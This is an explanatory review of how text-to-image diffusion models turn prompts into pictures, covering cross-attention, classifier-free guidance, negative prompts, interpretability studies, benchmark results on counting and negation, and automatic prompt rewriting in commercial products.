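# Understanding and steering text-to-image models through prompts and internal representations

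## How text-to-image models work and why they are hard to interpret

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's DALL-E made the technology widely known in January 2021, and image generation is now an ordinary part of chat assistants and design software. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools produce 4 billion images a week.

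Most text-to-image models that researchers can examine are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture remains. People can change the picture by changing the model's inputs, especially the wording of the prompt, or by changing the numbers inside the model. Both approaches work better when people know how the prompt affects the picture, but this is hard to find out, even for an open model where researchers can inspect every intermediate number.

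### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from October 2022, first passes a prompt such as "a red cube on a blue sphere" to its text encoder. The encoder is the language half of CLIP, a model that learned to match captions with images. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each. The output always has 77 positions. Here, the seven words and two markers for start and end fill nine of them, and padding fills the rest. Each position can draw on the positions before it, so the vector at "cube" may contain information about "red", and the vector at "sphere" may contain information about both colours. The image network receives the prompt only as the resulting table of 77 × 768 numbers, called the text embedding and written *c* in the formulas below.

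The picture begins as random numbers from a bell-curve distribution. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and processing them repeatedly would take a lot of computation, so the model works on a compressed version called the latent, which has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The seed fixes the starting noise. The same prompt, seed and settings produce the same image. Changing the seed produces a different cube on a different sphere, seen from another side or in another light, and sometimes with the colours swapped.

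What turns the noise into a picture is the denoising network, and its task is easiest to understand from its training. The training procedure compresses a real image into a clean latent z₀ and adds a known amount of random noise ε:

zₜ = αₜ z₀ + σₜ ε

Here t is the noise level, αₜ sets how much of the image remains and σₜ sets how much noise is added. The network receives the noisy latent zₜ, the level t and the text embedding c of the image's caption, and outputs a prediction ε̂ of the noise ε. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average squared difference between ε and ε̂. *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 81 studies, describes this as the widely used objective. It adds that some models predict the clean image instead, which is equivalent after a change of variables.

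Generation runs the process in reverse. Given the current latent, the network predicts the noise, and rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean latent:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − σₜ ε̂) / αₜ

At the start this estimate is poor. Very many pictures are compatible with near-pure noise and the words "a red cube on a blue sphere", and the guess with the smallest squared error is roughly their average, a blur. The sampler, which is the procedure that calls the network, therefore goes only part of the way. A common version mixes the estimate with the predicted noise at the next, lower noise level s:

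zₛ = αₛ ẑ₀ + σₛ ε̂

Suppose one number in the latent is 0.9, the noise level has α = 0.6 and σ = 0.8, and the network predicts noise of 0.75. The clean estimate is (0.9 − 0.8 × 0.75) / 0.6 = 0.5. If the next level has α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, the number becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. The sampler does this for all 16,384 numbers, then feeds the result back into the same network for another denoising step. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step. Most systems also apply guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt.

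Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching. They blend image and noise along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε, and the network predicts the direction ε − z₀ of that line. The sampler takes small steps against this direction, from t = 1 to t = 0. Understanding the network is much the same problem as in older models, because one network is still applied repeatedly to a latent that gets cleaner.

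After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into pixels. The decoder does not receive the prompt, so the latent already determines whether the cube is red.

### How the text reaches the image

Inside the denoising network, at any given layer, each region of the latent has its own vector. Cross-attention is the operation that lets a region draw information from the text embedding. Put the region vectors into a matrix H and write C for the text embedding. Three matrices of learned weights produce queries, keys and values:

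Q = H Wq,  K = C Wk,  V = C Wv

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

Each row of Q corresponds to a region of the image, and each row of K and V to a token of the prompt. The product Q Kᵀ contains a score for every pair of region and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query vector, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function then converts each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and each region receives the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

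Suppose a region in the upper half of the picture has a scaled score of 2 for "cube", 1 for "red" and 0 for "sphere". Ignoring the other tokens, the softmax turns these scores into weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the region receives most of its information from "cube", some from "red" and a little from "sphere".

Nothing in the formula ties "red" to "cube". The cube comes out red if the text encoder has already put some redness into the vector at "cube", or if the regions that draw on "cube" also give more weight to "red" than to "blue". Otherwise colours can leak from one object to the other, a common failure of these models. The network also repeats this operation across many layers, each with several attention heads (parallel copies with their own weights), and runs all the layers again at every denoising step.

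### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL use a U-Net as the denoising network. A U-Net shrinks the latent in stages to a small, abstract bottleneck and then enlarges it again, while skip connections carry fine detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Cross-attention layers feed in the text at several of these stages. The text embedding stays the same throughout, so the text and image representations remain separate, and researchers can study what passes from one to the other in the cross-attention layers.

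*From U-Nets to DiTs* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang) traces the field's move to diffusion transformers between 2021 and 2025. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and treats each patch as a token, much as a language model treats words. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes the layout of one example, FLUX.1, an open model family from Black Forest Labs. For an image of 512 × 512 pixels, FLUX.1 has 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. In its first 19 blocks, called "double-stream" blocks, image and text have separate weights and interact only in a joint attention operation. The 38 "single-stream" blocks that follow process image and text together.

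Joint attention uses the same formula as above, but the queries, keys and values now come from all 1,536 positions. Image patches still draw on words, but words now also draw on image patches and on each other, so the vector at "cube" changes from block to block and soon differs from what the text encoder supplied. This leaves no fixed text embedding for comparison and no bottleneck. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has a different design, in which all 24 blocks are double-stream and 13 have an additional attention operation for the image alone.

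This affects how far older findings apply. Lakhani and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2025 and found that the vast majority of interpretability studies concerned U-Nets. Researchers are already revising some assumptions from that period. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes its results as a correction to the conventional picture of text conditioning. According to its title, tokens that belong to the text template rather than to the user's description store meaning. A researcher who examined only the user's words, such as "red" and "cube", would miss these tokens.

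### Why the process is hard to follow

A diffusion model rewrites its whole latent at every step, whereas a language model, which also runs repeatedly, only adds a word each time. The diffusion model's weights are the same at step 1 and step 28, but its input has changed from noise to a nearly finished picture, so the same layer can do different work. Mazur and colleagues measured this in FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast version that needs only four steps, by tracing the activity of individual internal features back to its sources in earlier layers. Across 20 combinations of prompt and feature, the text stream supplied 89.9% of the attributed influence at the first step but only 5.4% at the last. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium changed in the same direction, but only about half as much. An explanation of one step therefore doesn't explain the whole image, and Mazur and colleagues note that each of their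 graphs accounts for one feature at one position and one step.

The amount of computation also makes these models hard to interpret. A 28-step run of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium evaluates its 24 blocks 672 times, and text takes part in the attention every time, so the word "red" does not enter the image at any single point. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, report an early causal study that found visual concepts such as artistic style spread over the layers of the denoising network but localisable within the text encoder. Later work by some of the same people did find particular cross-attention layers that matter most for style. But the best place to intervene can depend on the prompt. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, trained small interventions to add spectacles to people and characters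 drawn by SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. The intervention worked in the shrinking half of the U-Net for an image of Simba, and worked best in the enlarging half for an image of Jack Sparrow. These are a few sample images, not a systematic comparison, but they show why a researcher cannot assume that a layer that controls a concept in one image will control it in another.

Intermediate states are also hard to read because they have no built-in translation into words. In a language model, researchers can pass any layer's output through the final step that normally produces words to get a list of the words the model currently ranks highest. Lin and colleagues describe this technique, which is called the logit lens. The nearest equivalent in a diffusion model is to decode the estimate ẑ₀ partway through the run. This shows the picture so far, which is only a blur in the early steps.

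Partway through generation, the activations contain much more information about the final image than the blurry decoded picture does. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about the final image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network condenses the activations into 64 vectors and inserts them into the language model as if they were part of the question. Training used about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated images. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question was what colour the letter would be, which the prompt doesn't specify. At steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, the trained language model answered more accurately than a larger vision-language model that was given the decoded picture from the same step, and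 the gap was particularly large at step 6. When Yamamoto and colleagues withheld the activations or shuffled them between images, accuracy stayed low, so the language model was not just guessing from the question.

This is good evidence that the information exists early, but the words used to describe it come from the reader, which is itself a large neural network that nobody fully understands. A wrong answer may mean either that the colour is still undetermined or that the reader failed to detect it, and the experiment cannot show which. Yamamoto and colleagues also trained only one reader per step, on one image model.

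Even the finished images are hard to evaluate. In a language model, a researcher can measure an effect as the change in probability of a particular next word. There is no such number for "the cube is red", so somebody has to look at many images, because any single seed may give a red cube by luck. Mazur and colleagues had people label pairs of images without knowing which of the two came from the altered model. In the five experiments with three annotators, agreement between pairs of annotators was decent but not complete, at 0.71 to 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a vision-language model labelled the same images, its labels showed a difference in the same direction as the human annotator's, but a smaller one in at least one important comparison. Yamamoto and colleagues relied on an AI judge throughout and did not check it against people. If a judge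 only checks whether an image looks like a pencil sketch, a method that discards the scene and draws some other pencil sketch gets a perfect score. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore compared methods only at equal amounts of overall change to the image.

The term "latent space" is also ambiguous. Lakhani and colleagues point out that it can refer to the sequence of noisy images, the compressed latents or the activations inside the network, so two papers about "the latent space of diffusion models" may be about different objects.

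Commercial products are harder still to interpret because several models together determine what the user sees. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes language models that check a request before it reaches the image model, and a separate monitoring model that checks the inputs and the finished picture. OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. For the larger version of the model, 77.0% of these prompts ended in a harmless image, 21.9% in no image and 1.09% in a forbidden image that wasn't blocked. A user who receives no image can't tell whether the image model drew something unacceptable or never ran. Other components act on the request itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode", introduced in April 2026, that adds reasoning, tool use and live web search. Many products also use a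 language model to rewrite the user's prompt before any drawing starts, so a mistake in the picture may come from wording the user never saw.

### The leading models and the models under study

The best image models of late 2026 are closed, so outsiders can send requests but cannot inspect the weights. Arena is a website that ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous pictures. In the week of 23–29 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst was first with a score of 1430, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The newer GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, tested at its medium setting, followed with 1414. OpenAI had five of the top six places. Models from Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Google and the smaller company Reve ranked behind them, and ByteDance's new Seedream 5.5 was eleventh.

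OpenAI discloses little about how its image models work. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the company called Images 2.0 a "GPT for images" at launch and declined to tell reporters whether it used diffusion. It could instead be an autoregressive model, which produces an image piece by piece as a language model writes text, or a hybrid of the two. The system card for Images 2.5 describes the training data in general terms but omits the architecture. So it is unclear whether the account of denoising above applies to the world's most popular image generator. Lin and colleagues excluded unified models, which use one transformer to both understand and generate images, from their 2025 survey because they found no mechanistic studies of them.

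Researchers study open-weight models instead. The table gives scores from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* at the end of September 2026. Like Arena, this leaderboard uses votes between pairs of images, but its scores are on a different scale. The last column applies the usual Elo formula, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

| Model | Released | Weights | Score | Expected share of votes against the leader |
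|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | closed | 1195 | – |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | open | 1035 | 28% |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | open | 1000 | 25% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | open | 841 | 12% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | August 2024 | open | 803 | 9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | October 2024 | open | 759 | 8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | open | 677 | 5% |
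| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | open | 455 | 1% |

Open models themselves are not far behind. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, the highest-ranked of them, has only 7 billion parameters and produces an image in under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card (Martindale, 2026, *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*). Research on open models lags behind their release. Yamamoto and colleagues published in November 2026 on a model from October 2024, and Mazur and colleagues in June 2026 on one from August 2024.

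Part of the explanation is the amount of training required. Mazur and colleagues had to train a separate interpreting network for each block and each stream of FLUX.1, and lacked the resources to cover the 38 single-stream blocks, which make up two thirds of the model. Researchers also lack shared tools. Prakash and colleagues complain that methods for diffusion models are fragmented and tied to particular architectures, whereas language model researchers share mature software. Their toolkit is meant to fix this. Until something like it is widely used, researchers will have to redo much of the work to apply a method to a new image model.

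### Control from outside and from inside

Whether a model is open or closed determines which kinds of control are possible. Input-side control changes the prompt, seed, guidance strength, reference images or sketches without changing the network. Internal control changes the model's activations while it runs, or its weights beforehand. This requires access to the activations or weights, which only the makers of the leading products have for those models.

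Users can control a closed product only through the inputs its maker offers. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a "complexity" setting to the model, which governs how much the system plans a scene before generating it. Users can adjust this setting but cannot see what it changes inside the model.

A few techniques fall near the border between input-side and internal control. A user can learn an artificial word for a particular face or style by optimising its vector, which requires running gradients through the open weights. This counts as input-side control here because the learned vector enters with the prompt like any other word. A LoRA adapter is a small trainable addition to the weights, so it counts as internal control, even if the user only moves a slider to scale it up or down.

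### Three questions about a model's internals

Researchers use "interpret" for at least three activities, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. The first is finding out what the model represents, such as whether its activations contain the information that a cube is red. The second is finding out which parts of the network cause the cube to be red. The third is predicting what will happen if someone changes those parts, then making the change to test the prediction.

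The trained reader of Yamamoto and colleagues shows what the network represents, but a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. To look for causes, they took pairs of prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door, and scored 1,375 components of the network by their estimated influence on the reader's output. They then replaced the outputs of the top-scoring components in one prompt's run with those from the other's. Replacing 4 components switched the attribute in 56.2% of cases, and replacing 32 switched it in 86.3%, compared with 7.5% and 12.5% for the same numbers of randomly chosen components. A few dozen components therefore account for most of the effect, at least for the five attributes tested.

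An experiment by Mazur and colleagues on FLUX.1 [schnell] illustrates all three questions with a single problem. When asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. At the level of representation, the network contains a feature that is active on red areas of any object. Mazur and colleagues traced this feature back through the layers and found that features on the words "stop sign" strengthen it, while features for the requested colour weaken it, and that the effect of "stop sign" is often stronger. This causal explanation is partial. For features in the image stream, the traced features account for 46% of the signal on average, and error terms account for another 30%. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends where it does.

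If the causal account is right, suppressing the red feature should make the model produce the requested colour more often, and also suppressing the "stop sign" features that drive it should work better still. Mazur and colleagues tested this on eight prompts with 30 seeds each. The unaltered model produced the requested colour in 36.2% of images. Suppressing the red feature alone raised this to 56.2%, and suppressing it along with three features from the causal analysis raised it to 82.1%.

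A much simpler method, choosing the three companion features that tend to be active at the same time as the red feature, did nearly as well at 76.7%. The difference was not statistically significant. The causal analysis helped mainly by ruining the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7% for the simpler method. It did not help with "a blue strawberry on a white plate". A strawberry is recognisable partly by being red, and suppressing the features that link strawberries with red destroyed the strawberry on all 30 seeds.

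## Prompt wording, guidance strength and negative prompts

Most people control an image model by rewording the prompt. Retraining requires access to the weights, example images and computing time, and it can affect every later image. Rewording takes one more generation and leaves the model unchanged, so the user can go back to the old wording. Oppenlaender (2024), in *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation*, describes the practice as a conversation in which the user types a prompt, looks at the picture and adapts the prompt.

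In *Collaborative Generative AI*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reconstructed about 100,000 prompt-editing sequences from the logs of Stable Diffusion's public chat server. Users made 6.9 edits per sequence on average, and about 5% of sequences had more than 20. Of the edits, 47.0% replaced words, 29.9% inserted them, 21.1% deleted them and 2.0% reordered them. Oppenlaender points out that users have to relearn part of the skill of editing prompts whenever the model changes.

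### Which wordings matter

A prompt edit can change the subject ("a dog" to "a wolf"), add a style term ("in the style of Impressionism"), add a quality term ("highly detailed"), repeat a word or fill in detail. Much of the advice about these edits comes from users' trial and error. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Liu and Chilton, 2021) is an early exception. It reports controlled comparisons on VQGAN+CLIP, a system from before diffusion models that adjusts an image until CLIP rates it a good match for the prompt.

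Liu and Chilton combined 12 subjects with 12 styles and wrote each combination in nine ways, such as "love in the style of abstract art" and "an abstract painting of love". Two raters with art backgrounds looked at the nine images side by side and marked any that were clearly better or worse. The number of outliers was not significant (p = 0.55), but it was significant when the wording stayed fixed and the seed varied (p < 0.01). Liu and Chilton therefore advise users to work on keywords rather than phrasing and to try several seeds. But the raters' agreement in the phrasing test was almost exactly at chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.0013), so the test could easily have missed a real effect. It also measured only quality, not whether the content changed.

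Style words worked when the model associated them with the look the user wanted. In a further test of 51 styles, ink wash painting came out best. "Mola", a Latin American textile art, produced fish, because a mola is also a fish, and "action painting" produced people in action.

The attention formula suggests why repeating a word might work. In the earlier example, a region gave "cube", "red" and "sphere" weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the prompt contains "red" twice and both copies get the same score, their combined weight rises to 39%. In practice the text encoder gives the second "red" a different vector, so the gain is unpredictable.

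Better evidence supports adding detail to prompts. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge images for the 553 short prompts of GenEval, a widely used test of objects, colours, counts and positions. FLUX.1 [dev] satisfied 73.1% of the original prompts and 95.3% of longer versions written by a language model. However, detail can help only if the text encoder processes it, and a CLIP encoder drops everything past its 77 token positions.

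### Guidance strength

The words in a prompt have a weak effect unless the system amplifies them. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced the usual method, classifier-free guidance, in 2021. During training, the developers replace some captions with an empty text, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At each denoising step the system makes both predictions and combines them:

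ε̂ = ε̂(∅) + w [ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅)]

Here ε̂(∅) is the prediction without the prompt, ε̂(c) is the prediction with it, and w is the guidance strength. Suppose the prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At a strength of 7, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.3. At a strength of 1, it is 0.5, the same as the prediction with the prompt.

The value 2.3 lies far outside the range of the two predictions. In the earlier denoising example, the latent value was 0.9, α was 0.6 and σ was 0.8. With those values, a noise prediction of 0.5 gives a clean estimate of 0.83, while 2.3 gives −1.57. Very strong guidance can therefore produce harsh contrast and oversaturated colours.

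Strong guidance also reduces variety. A noise prediction indicates, up to a scaling factor, the direction in which noisy latents become less probable. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions then indicates how to make the latent match the prompt better. Multiplying the difference by w is roughly like sampling from

p(z) × p(c | z)ʷ

where p(z) is how common a picture is and p(c | z) is how well the prompt fits it. Suppose cats seen from the front and cats seen from behind are equally common, but the caption "a cat" fits them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. At w = 1, 60% of the pictures show the front. At w = 7, the ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5⁷ ≈ 17, and 94% do. Real samplers follow this distribution only approximately, but the tendency is the same: the most typical pictures crowd out the others. A user who wants variety can lower the strength, at the price of more images that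 miss part of the prompt.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt names what the user doesn't want, such as "lamp". The system uses the model's prediction for the negative prompt in place of its prediction without a prompt. If the prediction is 0.5 for the main prompt and 0.6 for "lamp", a guidance strength of 7 gives 0.6 + 7 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.1, compared with 2.3 without the negative prompt. Where the two prompts lead to the same prediction, the difference is zero and guidance exaggerates nothing, so the effect is largest where "lamp" would change the picture.

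Negative prompts don't require the network to understand negation. It receives only the noun, and subtracting the resulting prediction steers the image away from that content. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between steering away from content and following a negation in the prompt.

Ordinary negative prompts need two predictions per step, and several newer models make only one. FLUX.1 [dev] and FLUX.2 [dev] learned to imitate the guided prediction. They take the guidance strength as an input and never compute the prediction without the prompt, so a negative prompt has nothing to replace. Fast models such as SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell] run without any guidance. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image still accept negative prompts. Some software restores negative prompts in FLUX.1 [dev] by adding a second pass, which roughly doubles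 the computation.

### Writing "without" in the prompt

Where there is no separate field for negative prompts, the user has to write "a desk without a lamp", and this often fails. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) paired prompts such as "an ambulance is on the road" and "there is not an ambulance on the road". Nine annotators checked a sample of images from FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image-2512 without seeing the prompts. The unwanted thing was still visible in 87.3% of the images from negated prompts. The models reversed the instruction, drawing something only when the prompt negated it, in 0.5% of pairs.

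Gautam and colleagues also computed an automatic score by subtracting how strongly the concept appears with the negated prompt from how strongly it appears with the positive one. A perfect model would score 1. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. Midjourney v7, a closed model, did no better than the open ones. The absolute values are unreliable, since people found clear successes in 6.2% of cases and the automatic method found them in only 0.5%, but the gap between GPT-Image-1.5 and the open models is large and consistent.

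All three open models responded most to negation expressed as an ordinary antonym, such as "dirty" for "clean", and less to forms such as "unlit" or "no streetlights". A user is therefore probably better off naming the desired state than negating the undesired one.

Elfatairy and colleagues found a similar weakness with a stricter design, in which every named object must still appear, so an empty picture doesn't count as "a non-red cup". Across eleven open model configurations, accuracy for colour fell from 85.0% on prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% on prompts like "a non-red cup". The most likely explanation is that the word "red" makes the cup red whatever precedes it, though the benchmark lacks the control prompt for plain "cup" needed to confirm this. Missing cups can't explain most of the drop, since the same models drew the positive version well. If the models had ignored the phrase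 "non-red", we would expect higher accuracy, because most cups aren't red.

A model that is good at drawing what a prompt requests isn't necessarily good at leaving out what it excludes. FLUX.2 [dev] scored best on single positive statements, at 76.3%, but only 42.6% on negated ones. Janus-Pro-7B scored about 55% on both. Neither benchmark tested OpenAI's 2.5 or 2.6 image models.

### Prompt edits as experiments

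Anyone can study a closed model by changing one word of the prompt, keeping the seed fixed and measuring how the image changes. Users already do this informally. In *PromptMap*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) watched six experienced users and found that they compared wordings to learn how the model behaves. The users had trouble finding the right images to compare in a long history, especially after changing several parts of the prompt.

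Some products also don't let users set the seed. Gautam and colleagues could fix it in Midjourney v7 but not in GPT-Image-1.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Without a fixed seed, an experimenter needs many images per wording, because images vary a lot by chance from seed to seed. If a feature appears in about half of the images, the margin of error on the difference between two wordings is about 28 percentage points with 25 images per wording, and still 14 points with 100.

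Yue and Vance (2026) showed in *Same Layout, Different Count* that even a fixed seed isn't enough without controls. They prompted five open models for photos of a given number of everyday objects, then changed the number while keeping the same starting noise. For comparison, they made changes that should not affect the count: a new seed, digits instead of a number word, and "photograph" instead of "photo". The table shows how much the count changed in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium across 64 types of object. The values are average changes on a logarithmic scale, converted to factors, so 1.5 means roughly 50% more objects or a third fewer.

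| Change | Requests for 2, 4 or 8 objects | Requests for 12, 20 or 30 objects |
|---|---|---|
| A different number | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| A new seed | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| The same number in digits | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| "Photograph" for "photo" | 1.2 | 1.5 |

For small numbers, the number word clearly matters more than the irrelevant changes. For large ones, replacing "photo" with "photograph" changes the count nearly as much as replacing "twelve" with "twenty", so comparing only the two number words could make the number word seem to control the count. When people counted the objects, the larger of two requests between 12 and 25 produced more objects in 57% of the pairs that differed, and the uncertainty interval included 50%, the rate expected by chance. These results also qualify Liu and Chilton's advice to ignore phrasing, because a trivial rewording may change what is in a picture without affecting its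 quality.

### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods automate such tests and give every word in the prompt a score. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, adapted one called SMILE to generative models. The method makes many variants of a prompt, for example by leaving out words, and generates an output for each. It measures how far each output has moved from the original using the Wasserstein distance, which is the cost of reshaping one distribution into another. Finally it fits a simple linear model that predicts the movement from the words present, by minimizing

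Σⱼ wⱼ (Δⱼ − θ₀ − θ · zⱼ)²

Here Δⱼ is how much the output moves for variant j, zⱼ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain, and θ₀ is a constant. The weight wⱼ is larger for variants closer to the original prompt. The fitted numbers θ, one per word, form a heatmap over the prompt.

Dehghani gave the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing" to InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits existing pictures. If leaving out "snowing" moved the output by 0.8, leaving out "weather" moved it by 0.1, and leaving out both moved it by 0.9, the linear model would fit perfectly, and "snowing" would be eight times as influential as "weather". In Dehghani's tests, the variants with "snowing" did produce snowy scenes, and the others did not.

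If leaving out both words moved the output by only 0.5, no pair of scores would fit exactly, and the heatmap would show an approximation. This is a serious limitation for prompts such as "a red cube on a blue sphere", where the effect of "red" depends on "cube". The method also needs dozens of outputs to explain one prompt. Dehghani's image tests used editing models, where the existing picture constrains the result. The output is less constrained when a model starts from pure noise, so differences between seeds could easily hide the effect of a minor word.

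Comparing output images can show that a word affects the picture, but not where inside the model the effect arises or fails. In the counting experiment, for example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gives similar crowds for "twelve" and "twenty-five", and you can't tell from the images alone whether the text encoder distinguishes the two words. Yue and Vance looked inside the model and found that the encoder does distinguish large numbers, which could be read from the text conditioning in the right order. The number word also influenced the early denoising steps, but it didn't push the count in a consistent direction.

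Results from Elfatairy and colleagues suggest the same problem with negation. Replacing the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one trained to represent negation raised overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs used different guidance strengths, so this evidence is not conclusive. Results from commercial products are even less certain, because changing a word may also change how a second model rewrites the prompt.

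### Which failures remain

Several well-known failures have nearly disappeared from simple prompts. According to GenEval automatic scores reproduced in *DraCo* (2025), SDXL drew single objects correctly 98% of the time, but gave two objects their correct colours only 23% of the time and placed them correctly only 15%. By late 2025, people judged 96.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures correct on rewritten GenEval prompts, according to Kamath and colleagues. Even if every remaining error had been in the colours of two objects, about 80% of the pictures in that category would still have been correct.

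The automatic scores missed much of this progress. GenEval's scorer, which uses an older object detector, gave Gemini 75.4% on the original prompts, while people gave it 93.1%. In an audit in *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 images that the same scorer had rejected. Although GPT-5.5 is also an AI judge, its results agree with the human study. A low GenEval score for a recent model may therefore reflect the scorer's errors more than the model's.

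Image models still often fail when a prompt combines several requirements. Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 new prompts with 3 to 10 elements each, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Most of this gap arises because every element must be right for the whole prompt to be right. If each element succeeded independently 85.3% of the time, about 38% of the prompts would come out entirely right. Objects and attributes were mostly correct, though colours and materials ended up on the wrong object in crowded prompts. Results were weaker for counts, spatial relations and actions between animals. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but got their relative positions right only 60% of the time.

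Asking for an exact number of objects works for very small numbers, but accuracy drops quickly as the number rises. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025), GPT-4o's image generator produced the exact number in every test with one to three objects, in 92.5% of tests with four and in 12.5% with ten. For requested numbers between 12 and 30, Yue and Vance found exact counts in 21% of Qwen-Image's pictures, 13% of FLUX.2 [klein]'s and none of FLUX.1 [dev]'s. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [klein] still loosely follow the requested number up to 25, which an exact-match score doesn't show.

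Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, extended the range to 100 objects and found that all nine systems were weak above 50. Prompts that asked for a grid did better than those that asked for a natural scene or a random arrangement. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that objects placed without coordination end up in the same space and merge. If *n* objects land independently in *M* possible places, collisions remove about n(n − 1)/(2M) of them when n is small compared with M. With 200 places, the average loss is about 0.2 out of 10 objects and about 4 out of 40. The better results for grids fit this explanation but don't prove it, and people's counts of the objects in the images disagreed too much above 50 for precise comparisons. The OpenAI images in this benchmark came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, so they are weak evidence about OpenAI's current models.

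*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 prompts designed to be as hard as possible, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. OpenAI's recent GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst met every requirement in 14.9% of the tasks scored, and Google's Nano Banana Pro did so in 23.9%. On quantity and precision tasks, Sunburst scored 13.2% and Nano Banana Pro 17.1%, but Sunburst did better on spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, with 18.4% against 11.2%. These scores don't describe everyday use, since Hu and colleagues chose prompts that defeat leading models.

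Hu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, a language model, write programs to draw the pictures. The resulting pictures met every requirement in 40.5% of all tasks and in 40.8% of those about quantity and precision. A program can place 23 dice with a loop and check their sum, whereas an image model has to rely on what it has learned about how dice look. The program-drawn pictures scored lower for aesthetics, at 4.61 out of 10 against 5.51 for GPT Image 2.5.

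## Automatic prompt rewriting in commercial image generators

In many commercial products, a language model rewrites the user's request as a new, usually longer prompt, and the image model generates the image from that prompt. The image model therefore doesn't receive the words the user typed, as experiments with prompt wording require.

OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, gives an example of a rewritten prompt. The user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the original left open, and adds that the animals should be cute and friendly and the picture should have a "warm, heartwarming style". A user who sees only the picture could easily attribute these additions to the image model rather than to the rewriting.

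### Why companies rewrite prompts

OpenAI built prompt rewriting into DALL-E 3, its October 2023 image model, because of how it had trained the model. Captions from the web tend to name the main subject and leave out the background, colours and positions of objects. Betker, Goh and colleagues therefore trained a second model to write long descriptions of images, which they report in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. These descriptions made up 95% of DALL-E 3's training captions, and people wrote the other 5%.

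Training on long captions made image models better at following prompts, but models also adapt to the style of their training captions, even to trivial features. Betker and colleagues give the example of a model that works badly on prompts without a leading space because all its training captions began with one. A model trained on paragraphs likewise works best with paragraphs, but most people type only a few words, so OpenAI had GPT-4 expand their prompts.

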